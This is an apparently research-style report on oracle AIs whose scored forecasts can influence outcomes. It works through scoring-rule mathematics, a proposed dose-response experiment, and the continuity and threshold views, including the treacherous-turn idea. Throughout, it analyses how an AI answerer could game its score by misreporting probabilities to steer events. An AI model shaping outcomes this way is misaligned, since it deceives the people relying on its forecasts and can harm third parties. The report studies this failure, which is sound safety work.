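# Experiments that give a question-answering AI graded influence over the outcomes it is scored on

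## Background: question-answering AI, scored answers and the two views

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Some AI safety researchers have long thought this a more cautious way to build a very capable system than letting it act on its own. However, people act on the answers, so an oracle can still affect what happens. If developers train it by scoring each answer against later events, and its answers influence those events, it can raise its score either by predicting more accurately or by making its predictions come true, and the score is the same either way.

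Researchers could measure how readily training produces that nudging by giving copies of one system different amounts of influence over the outcomes, training them all, and comparing what they learn. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Existing work consists of mathematical theory, some toy simulations, and experiments on related kinds of misbehaviour.

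### The case for oracles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They review the ways its owners might control it and cautiously conclude that it is probably safer than an equally general AI left free to act.

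Bostrom returned to the subject in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which compares the oracle with the "genie", an AI that carries out one command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* summarizes the reasoning in the relevant chapter. A genie needs access to the world to do its work, so anyone who wants to confine it tightly might as well deny it that access, ask for blueprints, and do the building themselves. An oracle may also be useful even if its goals differ from its owners'. But Bostrom did not consider the matter settled. An oracle that works perfectly can still serve a bad owner, and each type of system could more or less imitate the others.

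Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that a question-answering AI could be free of goals. He argued that picking the one correct answer out of a vast number of wrong ones is already a search with an aim, and that an AI that searched hard enough might find that more computers, for example, would help. A simpler problem arises once the AI gives its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even if the confinement is perfect, "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

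### How an answer can change its own outcome

Bank runs are the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, a chapter of notes for a forecasting course, Shah and Steinhardt mention a bank that forecasters expect to be insolvent. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank runs short of cash. The forecast can come true this way without anyone lying or scheming, even though the bank might have survived if the forecasters had said nothing.

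A forecast can also make itself false. If a navigation app tells everybody leaving a concert that the back road is fastest, the back road fills up and is no longer fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the branch of machine learning that studies both kinds of case. The term "performative" comes from philosophers of language, who use it for utterances, such as "I apologise", that perform an action instead of describing something.

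When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one answer can be correct. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast would come true, and accuracy is not enough to determine which one the oracle gives. Rubi and Johannes worry that the choice will depend on predictability. An oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to steer towards whichever future is easiest to predict, and there is no particular reason to expect people to like that future.

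### Scoring a probability

This report calls an AI system an *answerer* if its developers train it to give answers, here mostly probabilities, and score it on them. A question reaches *resolution* when events settle its answer and so determine the score.

The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the answerer's announced probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An answerer that announces 70% gets $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the reward in training is the negative of the Brier score. The logarithmic score, for which higher is better, is the natural logarithm of the probability the answerer gave to the actual outcome. For the same 70% answer, it is $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ if the event happens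 and $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ if it doesn't.

Both rules reward honesty, in the following sense. Take an event whose chance of happening really is 70%, and see what various announcements earn on average:

| Announced probability | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 |

The true figure wins under both. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the event's chance is $q$, the average score works out as

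$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for announcing a probability other than $q$, and it is zero only when $p=q$. The other term measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest for a fair coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain.

A rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a recent system for training forecasters, define this to mean that, for every true distribution of outcomes, reporting that distribution gives a higher average score than reporting any other. There are infinitely many such rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe that turns any smooth, strictly convex function into one. Applied to the squaring function, it gives the Brier score, up to a term that the answerer cannot affect.

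The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. An answerer that gives 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Developers who train on the logarithmic score therefore usually set a minimum probability, and Ye and colleagues note that the rule is then no longer exactly proper.

All of this assumes that the announcement $p$ does not affect $q$, because the definition compares different announcements against the same $q$. This is normally true, so the assumption is easy to miss. With $q$ fixed, the uncertainty term $q(1-q)$ is the difficulty of the question, which the answerer cannot change. If the announcement affects $q$, the answerer can change that term too, and the proof that honesty gives the best expected score no longer holds.

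### Training on resolved questions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of what it tries and adjusting it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to forecasting, using a setup that later work has largely kept. They took 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave a language model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model wrote some reasoning and a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model gave no readable probability.

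The adjustment step compares the rewards of different answers to the same question. In one common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers each question several times, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the group average. If four attempts give 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.01, with an average of −0.265. The 90% attempt beat the average by 0.255, so the update makes the text that led to it more likely. The 20% attempt fell short by 0.375, so its text becomes less likely. Training then moves to the next question.

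Updates of this kind favour honesty only over many questions. If a single event happened, an answer of 100% would have earned more than 90%, whatever the evidence beforehand. But among events with a 70% chance given the evidence, about three in ten don't happen, and the heavy penalties on those lower the answers again.

The way the update handles rewards can upset that balance. GRPO in its original form also divides each reward gap by the spread of rewards within the group. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model that way without extra safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When they dropped the division, the figure was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues have since proved that the division can shift the probability that training favours, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. This matters for experiments on influence because an answerer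 that uses its influence may also give answers of exactly 0 or 1. A poorly chosen update rule could therefore produce what looks like influence-seeking in a model that has no influence.

The method is attractive because resolved events provide correct answers automatically, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. Turtel and colleagues trained on questions about past events, so nothing the model wrote could have changed the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment built on live questions, which the model answers before the events happen. The reward is again the negative Brier score, but here the model's answers could affect the outcomes if people acted on them.

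### Leverage and outcome-shaping

*Leverage*, written λ, is how strongly the answer moves the probability of the outcome. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The simplest way to write it down is as a mixture. If $b$ is the chance the event would have had anyway, and the answerer announces $p$, then the event's actual chance is

$$q = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\,p.$$

At λ = 0 the chance is $b$, as in ordinary forecasting. At λ = 1 it is whatever the answerer announced, which is roughly the position of the oracle in the stock market example, where every forecast comes out right. The formula covers forecasts that move the outcome towards what they predict. Self-defeating forecasts, as in the crowded back road example, would need a negative λ.

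Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of failing, and depositors take the answerer seriously enough that λ = 0.5. If the answerer announces 60%, the chance stays at 60%. That makes 60% a *self-consistent answer* (also called a fixed point), a probability that is still correct once it has been announced. Its average Brier score is 0.24. If the answerer announces 100% instead, the chance of failure rises to 80%. The announcement is wrong, since the bank still has a 20% chance of surviving, but it gets a better average Brier score of 0.20.

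The answerer therefore scores higher by overstating the danger, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Here 100% is the *best-scoring answer*, the one with the highest expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such an answer "performatively optimal" and stress that it need not be self-consistent. *Outcome-shaping* means choosing answers for their effect on the outcome. An answerer would be doing this if it had learned to announce 100% in this case because the announcement makes the bank more likely to fail.

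The scoring rule favours making the outcome more certain, in whichever direction is easier, rather than failure as such. For a sounder bank, with a 10% chance of failing, the same arithmetic favours announcing 0%, which happens to make the bank safer.

### Two views of the danger

People who agree on all this can still disagree about how the danger would appear as systems grow more capable and people rely on them more.

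The *continuity view* is that dangerous influence-seeking by answerers grows gradually, so that weaker systems give informative warning. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), holds a similar view about AI in general. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Barak calls reality "much more continuous" than the book suggests, and expects to see many failures of growing size well before any catastrophe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states a similar view as company policy. OpenAI once thought of artificial general intelligence as a single discontinuous moment, but now regards the first such system as one point in a series and holds that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

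The *threshold view* is that dangerous influence-seeking appears abruptly past some point, so good behaviour below that point is little evidence of good behaviour above it. Its best-known defenders, again for AI in general, are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book Barak was responding to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, their online supplement to the book, separates the conditions Before an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to from the conditions After. All testing has to happen Before, but the results have to hold After. They compare this to making a co-worker mock dictator of a town to learn what he would do with a real army. The view allows for ability to increase smoothly, because the options open to the system can still change all at once.

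Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the older version, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. People usually remember the version where the AI hides its intentions, but Bostrom also describes one that starts without concealment. An AI whose goal is to please its sponsor is helpful and charming until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This version is closer to the case of a question-answering AI, because honest forecasting might be the best policy the AI has found until it discovers that its answers affect the outcomes it is scored on.

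None of these authors was writing specifically about scored forecasts, and Barak or Soares might well object to having a general position narrowed to that case. But the narrow versions have the advantage that an experiment can provide evidence for or against them.

### The basic design

In medicine, a dose-response experiment gives different groups different amounts of a drug and plots the effect against the amount. The plot shows whether the drug has an effect, and whether that effect builds up steadily, levels off, or stays at zero until some dose and then rises sharply. In experiments on answerers, the dose is how much leverage the answerer has over the outcome, and the response is how much outcome-shaping it does.

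The proposed procedure starts with several identical copies of one model. The experimenter builds a training environment in which they control how each question resolves, so they can set the leverage λ to any value. They train one copy at λ = 0, as the control, and the others at increasing values. Everything else stays the same, including the questions, the scoring rule and the number of training steps. They then measure how far each copy's answers have moved from the self-consistent answer towards the best-scoring one, and plot that against λ. Training is noisy, so each value of λ needs several *runs*, where a run is one complete training of a model from one random seed. The experimenter also has to check the *delivered leverage*, the leverage measured in the running environment, because it may differ from the value they set.

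Why separate copies, when it would be cheaper to take a single model and turn λ up as training goes on? Because a model that has reached λ = 0.6 in that way has also had more training than it had at λ = 0.2, and it carries along whatever it picked up in between. A sudden change in its behaviour could come from the dose, from the extra training or from the order of events, and the plot couldn't separate them. (Turning λ up on one model is still a reasonable experiment, since real systems may well gain influence while they are being trained. It just answers a different question.)

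In an early toy experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company headed for a profit of 6 with a forecast of 6 ended up with 7.8. The network received feedback only when nobody saw its prediction. It learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, but its public predictions remained wrong. The experiment illustrates a way of withholding the reward for influence. It cannot show how behaviour depends on the amount of influence, because the strength of the effect never varied and the network never trained on outcomes it had affected.

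Across a range of doses, the two views predict different curves for outcome-shaping plotted against leverage. On the continuity view, outcome-shaping should rise gradually with leverage and be small but measurable at low doses. On the threshold view, the low-dose copies should look just like the control, and outcome-shaping should rise suddenly at the *onset*, the leverage at which it first passes a level fixed in advance. Some of the curve's shape, however, will come from the scoring rule and not from the model. For the bank with a 60% chance of failing, the best-scoring answer under the Brier score is 60% at λ = 0 and already 100% at λ = 0.5, so even an answerer that always found the best score would produce a curve with a bend in it.

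## How influence over the outcome changes the best-scoring answer

Interpreting the curve from a dose-response experiment requires knowing what a perfect score-maximiser would do at each dose. This imaginary answerer knows the chance of every event and its own influence over the outcome, and always gives the answer with the highest expected score. Its behaviour follows algebraically from the scoring rule, but a given training method may or may not push a real model towards that behaviour.

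As before, $b$ is the chance the event would have had anyway and $p$ is the announced probability. The event's actual chance now depends on the announcement, so it is convenient to write it as a function:

$$f(p) = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\,p.$$

Announcing $b$ leaves the chance at $b$, so $b$ is a self-consistent answer, and below full leverage it is the only one. An honest forecaster would also announce $b$.

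### The Brier score at low leverage

The average Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use this split to explain why influence can improve an answerer's score. An answerer with influence can accept a little inaccuracy (the first term) to make the event more predictable (the second term, the outcome's variance).

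Let $d = p - b$ be the distance between the announcement and the honest answer. The outcome follows the announcement by $\lambda d$, which leaves an error of $(1-\lambda)d$. Substituting both and collecting terms gives

$$b(1-b) + \lambda(1-2b)\,d + (1-2\lambda)\,d^2.$$

The honest answer, $d=0$, scores $b(1-b)$. For an event less likely than not, the middle term rewards moving down. The last term is the price of moving, and it shrinks as leverage grows. Below $\lambda = 1/2$ the expression is a bowl-shaped parabola in $d$, with its lowest point at $d = -\lambda(1-2b)/[2(1-2\lambda)]$. The best-scoring answer is therefore

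$$p^* = \frac{2(1-\lambda)\,b - \lambda}{2(1-2\lambda)},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a more general version in which auditors may catch a misreport and fine the forecaster. Setting the fine to zero gives the formula above.

Here is what it implies for an event with a 30% chance, where honesty scores 0.21:

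| Leverage λ | Best-scoring answer | Event's actual chance | Score gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0027 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.0090 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.0600 |

The answer falls from 30% to 15% as leverage rises from 0 to 0.3, then reaches zero after only another 0.075. It stays there as leverage rises further, although the event's chance keeps falling. For any event with $b$ below one half, the answer reaches zero at $\lambda = 2b/(1+2b)$. Likely events are the mirror image, with the answer rising to 1. The answer for a 5% event reaches zero at a leverage of only 0.09, but it starts just five percentage points above zero.

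The effect on the world starts even more slowly. Until the answer reaches 0 or 1, the event's chance moves away from one half by

$$\frac{\lambda^2\,|1-2b|}{2(1-2\lambda)}.$$

When the leverage $\lambda$ is small, its effect on the outcome's probability grows roughly with $\lambda^2$, because the best exaggeration is roughly proportional to $\lambda$ and only a fraction $\lambda$ of it reaches the outcome. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of the 30% event falls to 29.75%, a change few people would call dangerous.

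The gain over honesty is also quadratic at low doses:

$$\frac{\lambda^2(1-2b)^2}{4(1-2\lambda)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gain is 0.0005, while the score on a single 30% question varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If outcomes are independent, the standard error of the average would shrink to the size of the gain only after about 134,000 resolved questions. At $\lambda = 0.3$, about 400 would be enough. Under this scoring rule, low-dose models should therefore look just like the control even if they are fully disposed to exploit any influence they have, so that result would be weak evidence for the threshold view.

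The same algebra covers self-defeating forecasts, where λ is negative. For the 30% event at $\lambda = -0.4$, the best-scoring answer is about 34%, and announcing it lowers the actual chance to about 28%. The event becomes more predictable even though the answer moves towards 50%, so someone who looked only for overconfident answers would miss this effect. Chan also modelled a different kind of self-defeating forecast, in which confident announcements move the event's probability towards 50%, and the best-scoring answers were again less extreme than the truth.

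### The jump for an even question

If the event has a 50% chance, the middle term of the parabola vanishes and the average score is just

$$0.25 + (1-2\lambda)\,d^2.$$

Below $\lambda = 1/2$, any move away from 50% worsens the score, so the perfect maximiser answers 50%, which is completely honest. At $\lambda = 1/2$, every answer from 0% to 100% scores 0.25. Above $\lambda = 1/2$, the parabola turns upside down, and 0% and 100% tie for the best score. At $\lambda = 0.51$, the maximiser answers 0% or 100%, and the event's chance becomes 24.5% or 75.5% respectively.

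The onset is perfectly sudden, even though the answerer's abilities and aims are the same at every dose. This suddenness comes from the sign of $1-2\lambda$, although it looks like what the threshold view predicts.

The score itself changes continuously at the threshold, $\lambda = 0.5$. Above it, the gain over honesty is $(2\lambda-1)/4$, which is 0.005 at $\lambda = 0.51$ and 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.6$. Because the gain is so small just above the threshold, training only weakly favors departing from honesty there, and a real model would probably shift at a higher $\lambda$ and more gradually than the ideal one.

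The best-scoring answer can also change sharply when the event's chance is not exactly 50%. For an event with a 49% chance, the best-scoring answer is 47% at $\lambda = 0.4$, 44.5% at 0.45 and 24.5% at 0.49, and it reaches zero just before 0.5. This curve is continuous, but an experiment that tested only the doses 0.4 and 0.5 would show a drop from 47% to zero.

The special role of one half is a case of a general theorem. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) studied when a predictor's expected loss, counting its own influence, stays bowl-shaped. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the loss is guaranteed to keep this shape only while the strength of the influence is at most $\gamma/2\beta$, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the prediction changes and β measures how strongly its slope responds to a change in the data. For the Brier score,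 both are 2 and the strength is λ, so the threshold is $\lambda = 1/2$. They also constructed a problem in which, above the threshold, the only self-consistent prediction has the worst expected loss. The same happens with the even question, where 50% is the worst available answer once λ passes one half.

When $\lambda$ is above one half, a question can also have two answers that no small change would improve. For the 30% event at $\lambda = 0.8$, the honest answer scores 0.21, announcing 100% scores 0.14, and announcing 0% scores 0.06 (lower is better). The best answer is 0%, but a model that started with very high answers could improve its score by going higher, and might settle at 100%. Two runs at the same $\lambda$ could therefore end up at opposite extremes.

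The jump at $\lambda = 1/2$ concerns which answer scores best. It is easy to confuse with another threshold in the literature, which concerns whether repeated retraining converges. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when a predictor converges if its developers keep retraining it on data that its earlier versions influenced. Miller and colleagues note that the known convergence guarantee for a single predictor extends to $\gamma/\beta$, twice their own threshold. For networks of predictors that influence one another's data, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, found a sharp boundary between retraining that reliably converges and cases where losses accumulate.

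### How the scoring rule changes the curve

Under the logarithmic score the even question still has a threshold at one half, but the answer does not leap to the extremes. It is easiest to see in log-odds, $x = \ln[p/(1-p)]$, which is 0 for a 50% answer and grows without limit as the answer approaches certainty. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

$$\lambda\,x = (1-\lambda)\,\sinh x, \qquad\text{so either } x = 0 \text{ or } \frac{\sinh x}{x} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

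The ratio $\sinh x/x$ is never below 1, so the second equation has a solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds one half. Past that point, the honest answer scores worse than any nearby answer, and two equally good answers branch off, one on each side. The branches move away from the honest answer steeply but continuously. The upper one is 62% at $\lambda = 0.51$, 75% at 0.55, 83.5% at 0.6 and 96% at 0.8. The lower one mirrors it, with 16.5% at $\lambda = 0.6$. Neither branch reaches certainty before full leverage, because a certain answer that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty.

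The gain just above the threshold is even smaller than with the Brier score. At $\lambda = 0.51$, answering 62% improves an expected score of −0.693 by about 0.0003.

For the event with a 30% chance, the two rules start out close together and then separate:

| Leverage λ | Best answer, Brier score | Best answer, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.205 |
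| 0.375 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.062 |

Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment on the same question, with equally influence-seeking models, and one could report a curve that reaches the floor at 0.375 while the other reports a curve that never reaches it.

Under less familiar scoring rules, a very small influence can abruptly change the best answer, even when the event's probability is well away from 50%. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model with five strictly proper rules, on 7,076 questions that had already resolved. One of the rules, called Beta(8,8), concentrates its penalties on answers near 50% and hardly distinguishes between 30% and 0%. For an event with a 30% chance and no influence, its average score is −0.148 for the honest answer and −0.150 for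 an answer of 0%. An answer of 0% starts to score better than the honest answer at a leverage of about 0.015, and by 0.1 it is the best answer. An answerer that only maximises its score would therefore answer 0% at a leverage of 0.1, compared with 27.5% under the Brier score.

That calculation assumes an ideal maximiser. Turtel and colleagues' models had no influence over their questions, but they still differed depending on the scoring rule used to train them. On 965 questions kept back for testing, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the model trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. Its probabilities differed from how often events happened by an average of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the model trained on Beta(8,8). The main comparison used one run per rule, so some of the differences may be noise. Even so, an experimenter comparing scoring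 rules should train a separate control at $\lambda = 0$ for each.

### Averaging over many questions

Experiments use many questions, and the level of influence at which the best answer reaches 0 or 1 varies between them. Suppose that the undisturbed chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a perfect maximiser answers under the Brier score. For $\lambda$ up to $1/2$, its best answer is 0 or 1 on a fraction $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ of the questions. On average, its answers differ from the honest ones by $\lambda/[4(1-\lambda)]$, and the events' chances move by $\lambda$ times that amount.

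| Leverage λ | Questions answered 0 or 1 | Average shift in the answer | Average shift in the event's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.3 | 43% | 10.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.4 | 67% | 16.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.6 | 100% | 25 points | 15 points |

The averages show no jump. They rise more and more steeply, with a kink at one half, where the answers reach the limit of their range. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that influence-seeking grows gradually, although it appeared all at once on the even questions in the same data.

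The shape of the average curve therefore depends on the mix of questions. If most were toss-ups, the curve would again rise steeply near one half, and if most were lopsided, it would bend much earlier. This can be easily corrected for by grouping the questions by their undisturbed chance and comparing each group with its own ideal curve.

### Influence that does not follow a straight line

Real influence is unlikely to be linear. For instance, people may ignore a forecast until it crosses some alarming level, then all react together. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let the event's probability depend on the announced forecast in almost any way, and asked whether a score-maximiser would still give a self-consistent answer.

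Their argument starts from $G(p)$, the expected score of an answer $p$ that is exactly right. For every strictly proper rule this function is U-shaped or at least curves upwards, since being right about a near-certainty can pay more than being right about a toss-up. Let $g$ be its slope and $g'$ its curvature. If the best-scoring answer lies strictly between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}.$$

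The left side is the answer's error. On the right, $f'(p)$ is the local leverage, $g$ measures how much the score would rise if the outcome's probability were more extreme, and $g'$ measures how heavily the rule penalizes small errors. For the Brier score, $g/g'$ is $p - 1/2$.

A best-scoring answer between 0 and 1 can be self-consistent only if the right side is zero. That requires either that the announcement has no influence at that point or that $g$ is zero there, which under the Brier and logarithmic scores happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the curve $f$ is drawn at random from any reasonably smooth distribution, then almost surely no answer between 0 and 1 is both best-scoring and self-consistent. The even question, where honesty stayed optimal up to one half, is one of the probability-zero exceptions.

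Chan has a stronger result for linear influence. Under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike, any leverage above zero makes some small departure from honesty profitable, unless the event is certain or exactly even. Fines don't remove this incentive in Chan's model, because the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport while the benefit grows in direct proportion to it, so the benefit of a small enough misreport exceeds the fine.

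*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the post that became Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, explains the incentive with an analogy. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely buys every contract on offer at up to 70 cents, and then wants the event to happen. If buying one more contract at 71 cents makes the event slightly more likely, the rise in value of the contracts the trader already owns may outweigh the small loss on the new one.

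### How wrong the best-scoring answer can be

The same equation limits how far the best-scoring answer can be from the event's actual chance. The limit is $\lambda/2$ under the Brier score and about $0.22\lambda$ under the logarithmic score, where $\lambda$ is now the steepest slope of the influence curve. When $\lambda$ is 0.25, these limits are roughly 12 and 5 percentage points. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the best-scoring answer differs from the self-consistent answer by at most the limit for that score divided by $1-\lambda$.

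Oesterheld and colleagues checked the limits numerically for straight-line influence by computing the best answer for many leverages and self-consistent answers, without training a model. Some questions reached the limits exactly at every leverage up to 0.5, and errors above 5 or 10 points were common.

The largest error shrank again as $\lambda$ rose above 0.5. The formulas for the Brier score show why. In this range, the error is largest when the question is almost even and the answer is 0%. The event then still has a $(1-\lambda)/2$ chance of happening, which is 25% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 5% at $\lambda = 0.9$ and zero at full leverage. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of outcome-shaping, because it can improve as the answerer's control over events becomes complete.

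For questions with two outcomes, a better scoring rule can in principle keep the best-scoring answer as close to the truth as desired. The error depends on $g/g'$, and an exponential rule with $g(p) = e^{Kp}$ makes that ratio $1/K$ everywhere, so increasing $K$ shrinks the error. But a large $K$ also makes the penalty for a misreport vary enormously with the probability. Keeping errors within one percentage point at a leverage of 0.5 takes $K = 50$, and a small misreport near 67% is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A model trained on such a rule might learn almost nothing about questions with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that penalties vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee, so a different formula would not avoid the problem.

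With three or more outcomes, not even that is possible. When there are two, an answer can only move up or down, and the rule can be made steep in that one direction. With three, the possible answers form a triangle, and $G$ has contour lines along which correct answers all score the same. An answerer can misreport by moving along a contour. If the true probabilities respond by shifting to where $G$ is higher, the misreport can outscore every nearly accurate answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every proper rule, the world could respond to answers in a way that causes this, and that the unavoidable error is at least proportional to leverage when leverage is small. An experimenter who wants the cleanest theory to compare with should therefore use yes-or-no questions.

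### When the influence runs through a decision

Forecasts often influence events by helping someone choose. Boeken and colleagues, adapting an example from Othman and Sandholm, describe two options that succeed 50% and 25% of the time. A decision-maker asks for a forecast of each and picks the one with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the better option and a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better option and 25% for the other, the decision-maker picks the worse one and the score improves to 0.19, because an option that succeeds 25% of the time is easier to predict than one that succeeds half the time. The false forecast is never scored because the decision-maker doesn't try the better option.

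In a variant of this example with adjustable influence, the decision-maker follows the forecasts with probability λ and otherwise tosses a coin, so every forecast has some chance of being tested. Exactly honest forecasts are optimal until λ reaches $\sqrt5 - 2$, about 0.24. Past that point, the best-scoring forecasts jump from 50% and 25% to about 35% each, with the forecast for the worse option slightly higher. This happens at a fairly low level of influence under the ordinary Brier score, and the change is sudden because the decision-maker's choice can only switch from one option to the other.

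Boeken and colleagues go on to prove that no ordinary scoring rule, under mild conditions, makes correct forecasts optimal across all such situations. Their way out is to stop paying for predictability. If the same forecast can face $n$ independent resolutions, of which a fraction $\hat p$ come out yes, then

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

is on average equal to the squared inaccuracy alone, with the outcome's variance removed. It needs at least two resolutions per forecast. History supplies only one, but a simulated environment can supply as many as the experimenter wants. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another route and scores several forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest, which removes the incentive to influence events.

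### Five outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear worlds and computed the best-scoring answer in 948 of them, abandoning the other 52 because each took more than two minutes. The average distance between the best-scoring answer and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the worlds had distances above 0.138. The best-scoring answer was farther from the self-consistent answer, at an average distance of 0.152.

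The theoretical limits were much looser here than for two outcomes. They exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, so they are nearly useless as predictions.

The strength of the influence explained only about a tenth of the variation in error between worlds (a correlation of 0.31). The error also tended to be larger the further the self-consistent answer lay from giving all five outcomes equal chances, and this correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.41. If the models at different doses received different questions, differences between the questions could easily hide the effect of the dose. Every dose should therefore use the same questions, with the ideal answer computed for each one.

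## Which training methods reward the answerer for its influence

A model learns only from the updates its developers apply, and many training methods compute those updates without counting how its answers affect events. Unlike a perfect score-maximiser, which takes full account of that effect, a model trained this way could have complete influence over every outcome and still learn to forecast honestly. An experimenter therefore has to check whether training rewards influence, as well as how much influence the environment allows. A flat dose-response curve, where behaviour doesn't change as influence grows, might only mean that training never rewarded influence.

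### Questions that have already resolved

The simplest way to train a forecaster on real outcomes is to use past events. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on past questions in chronological order. They used each question only once, because if the model saw a question again, it would already have learned the outcome. Their best version also trained on 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts. On 1,265 later questions, its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

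In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model use about 248,000 news articles to write questions with more possible answers than yes and no, such as who would be the next prime minister of Ukraine. Another model discarded the bad questions and edited out hints. Before this editing, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer outright, and a model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting. The 52,183 questions they kept make up the OpenForesight dataset, which a workshop abstract with the same title calls NewsCast. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters.

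In both projects leverage is zero by construction, because the dataset already contains every outcome.

The open-ended reward would behave quite differently from the Brier score if someone reused it where answers do have leverage. The model names an answer and gives a probability $p$ that it is right. It earns $2p-p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong, plus a bonus of 1 for being right. Chandak and colleagues added the bonus because a model without it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. If the named answer has a chance $f$ of being right, the average reward works out as

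$$f + f^2 - (p-f)^2.$$

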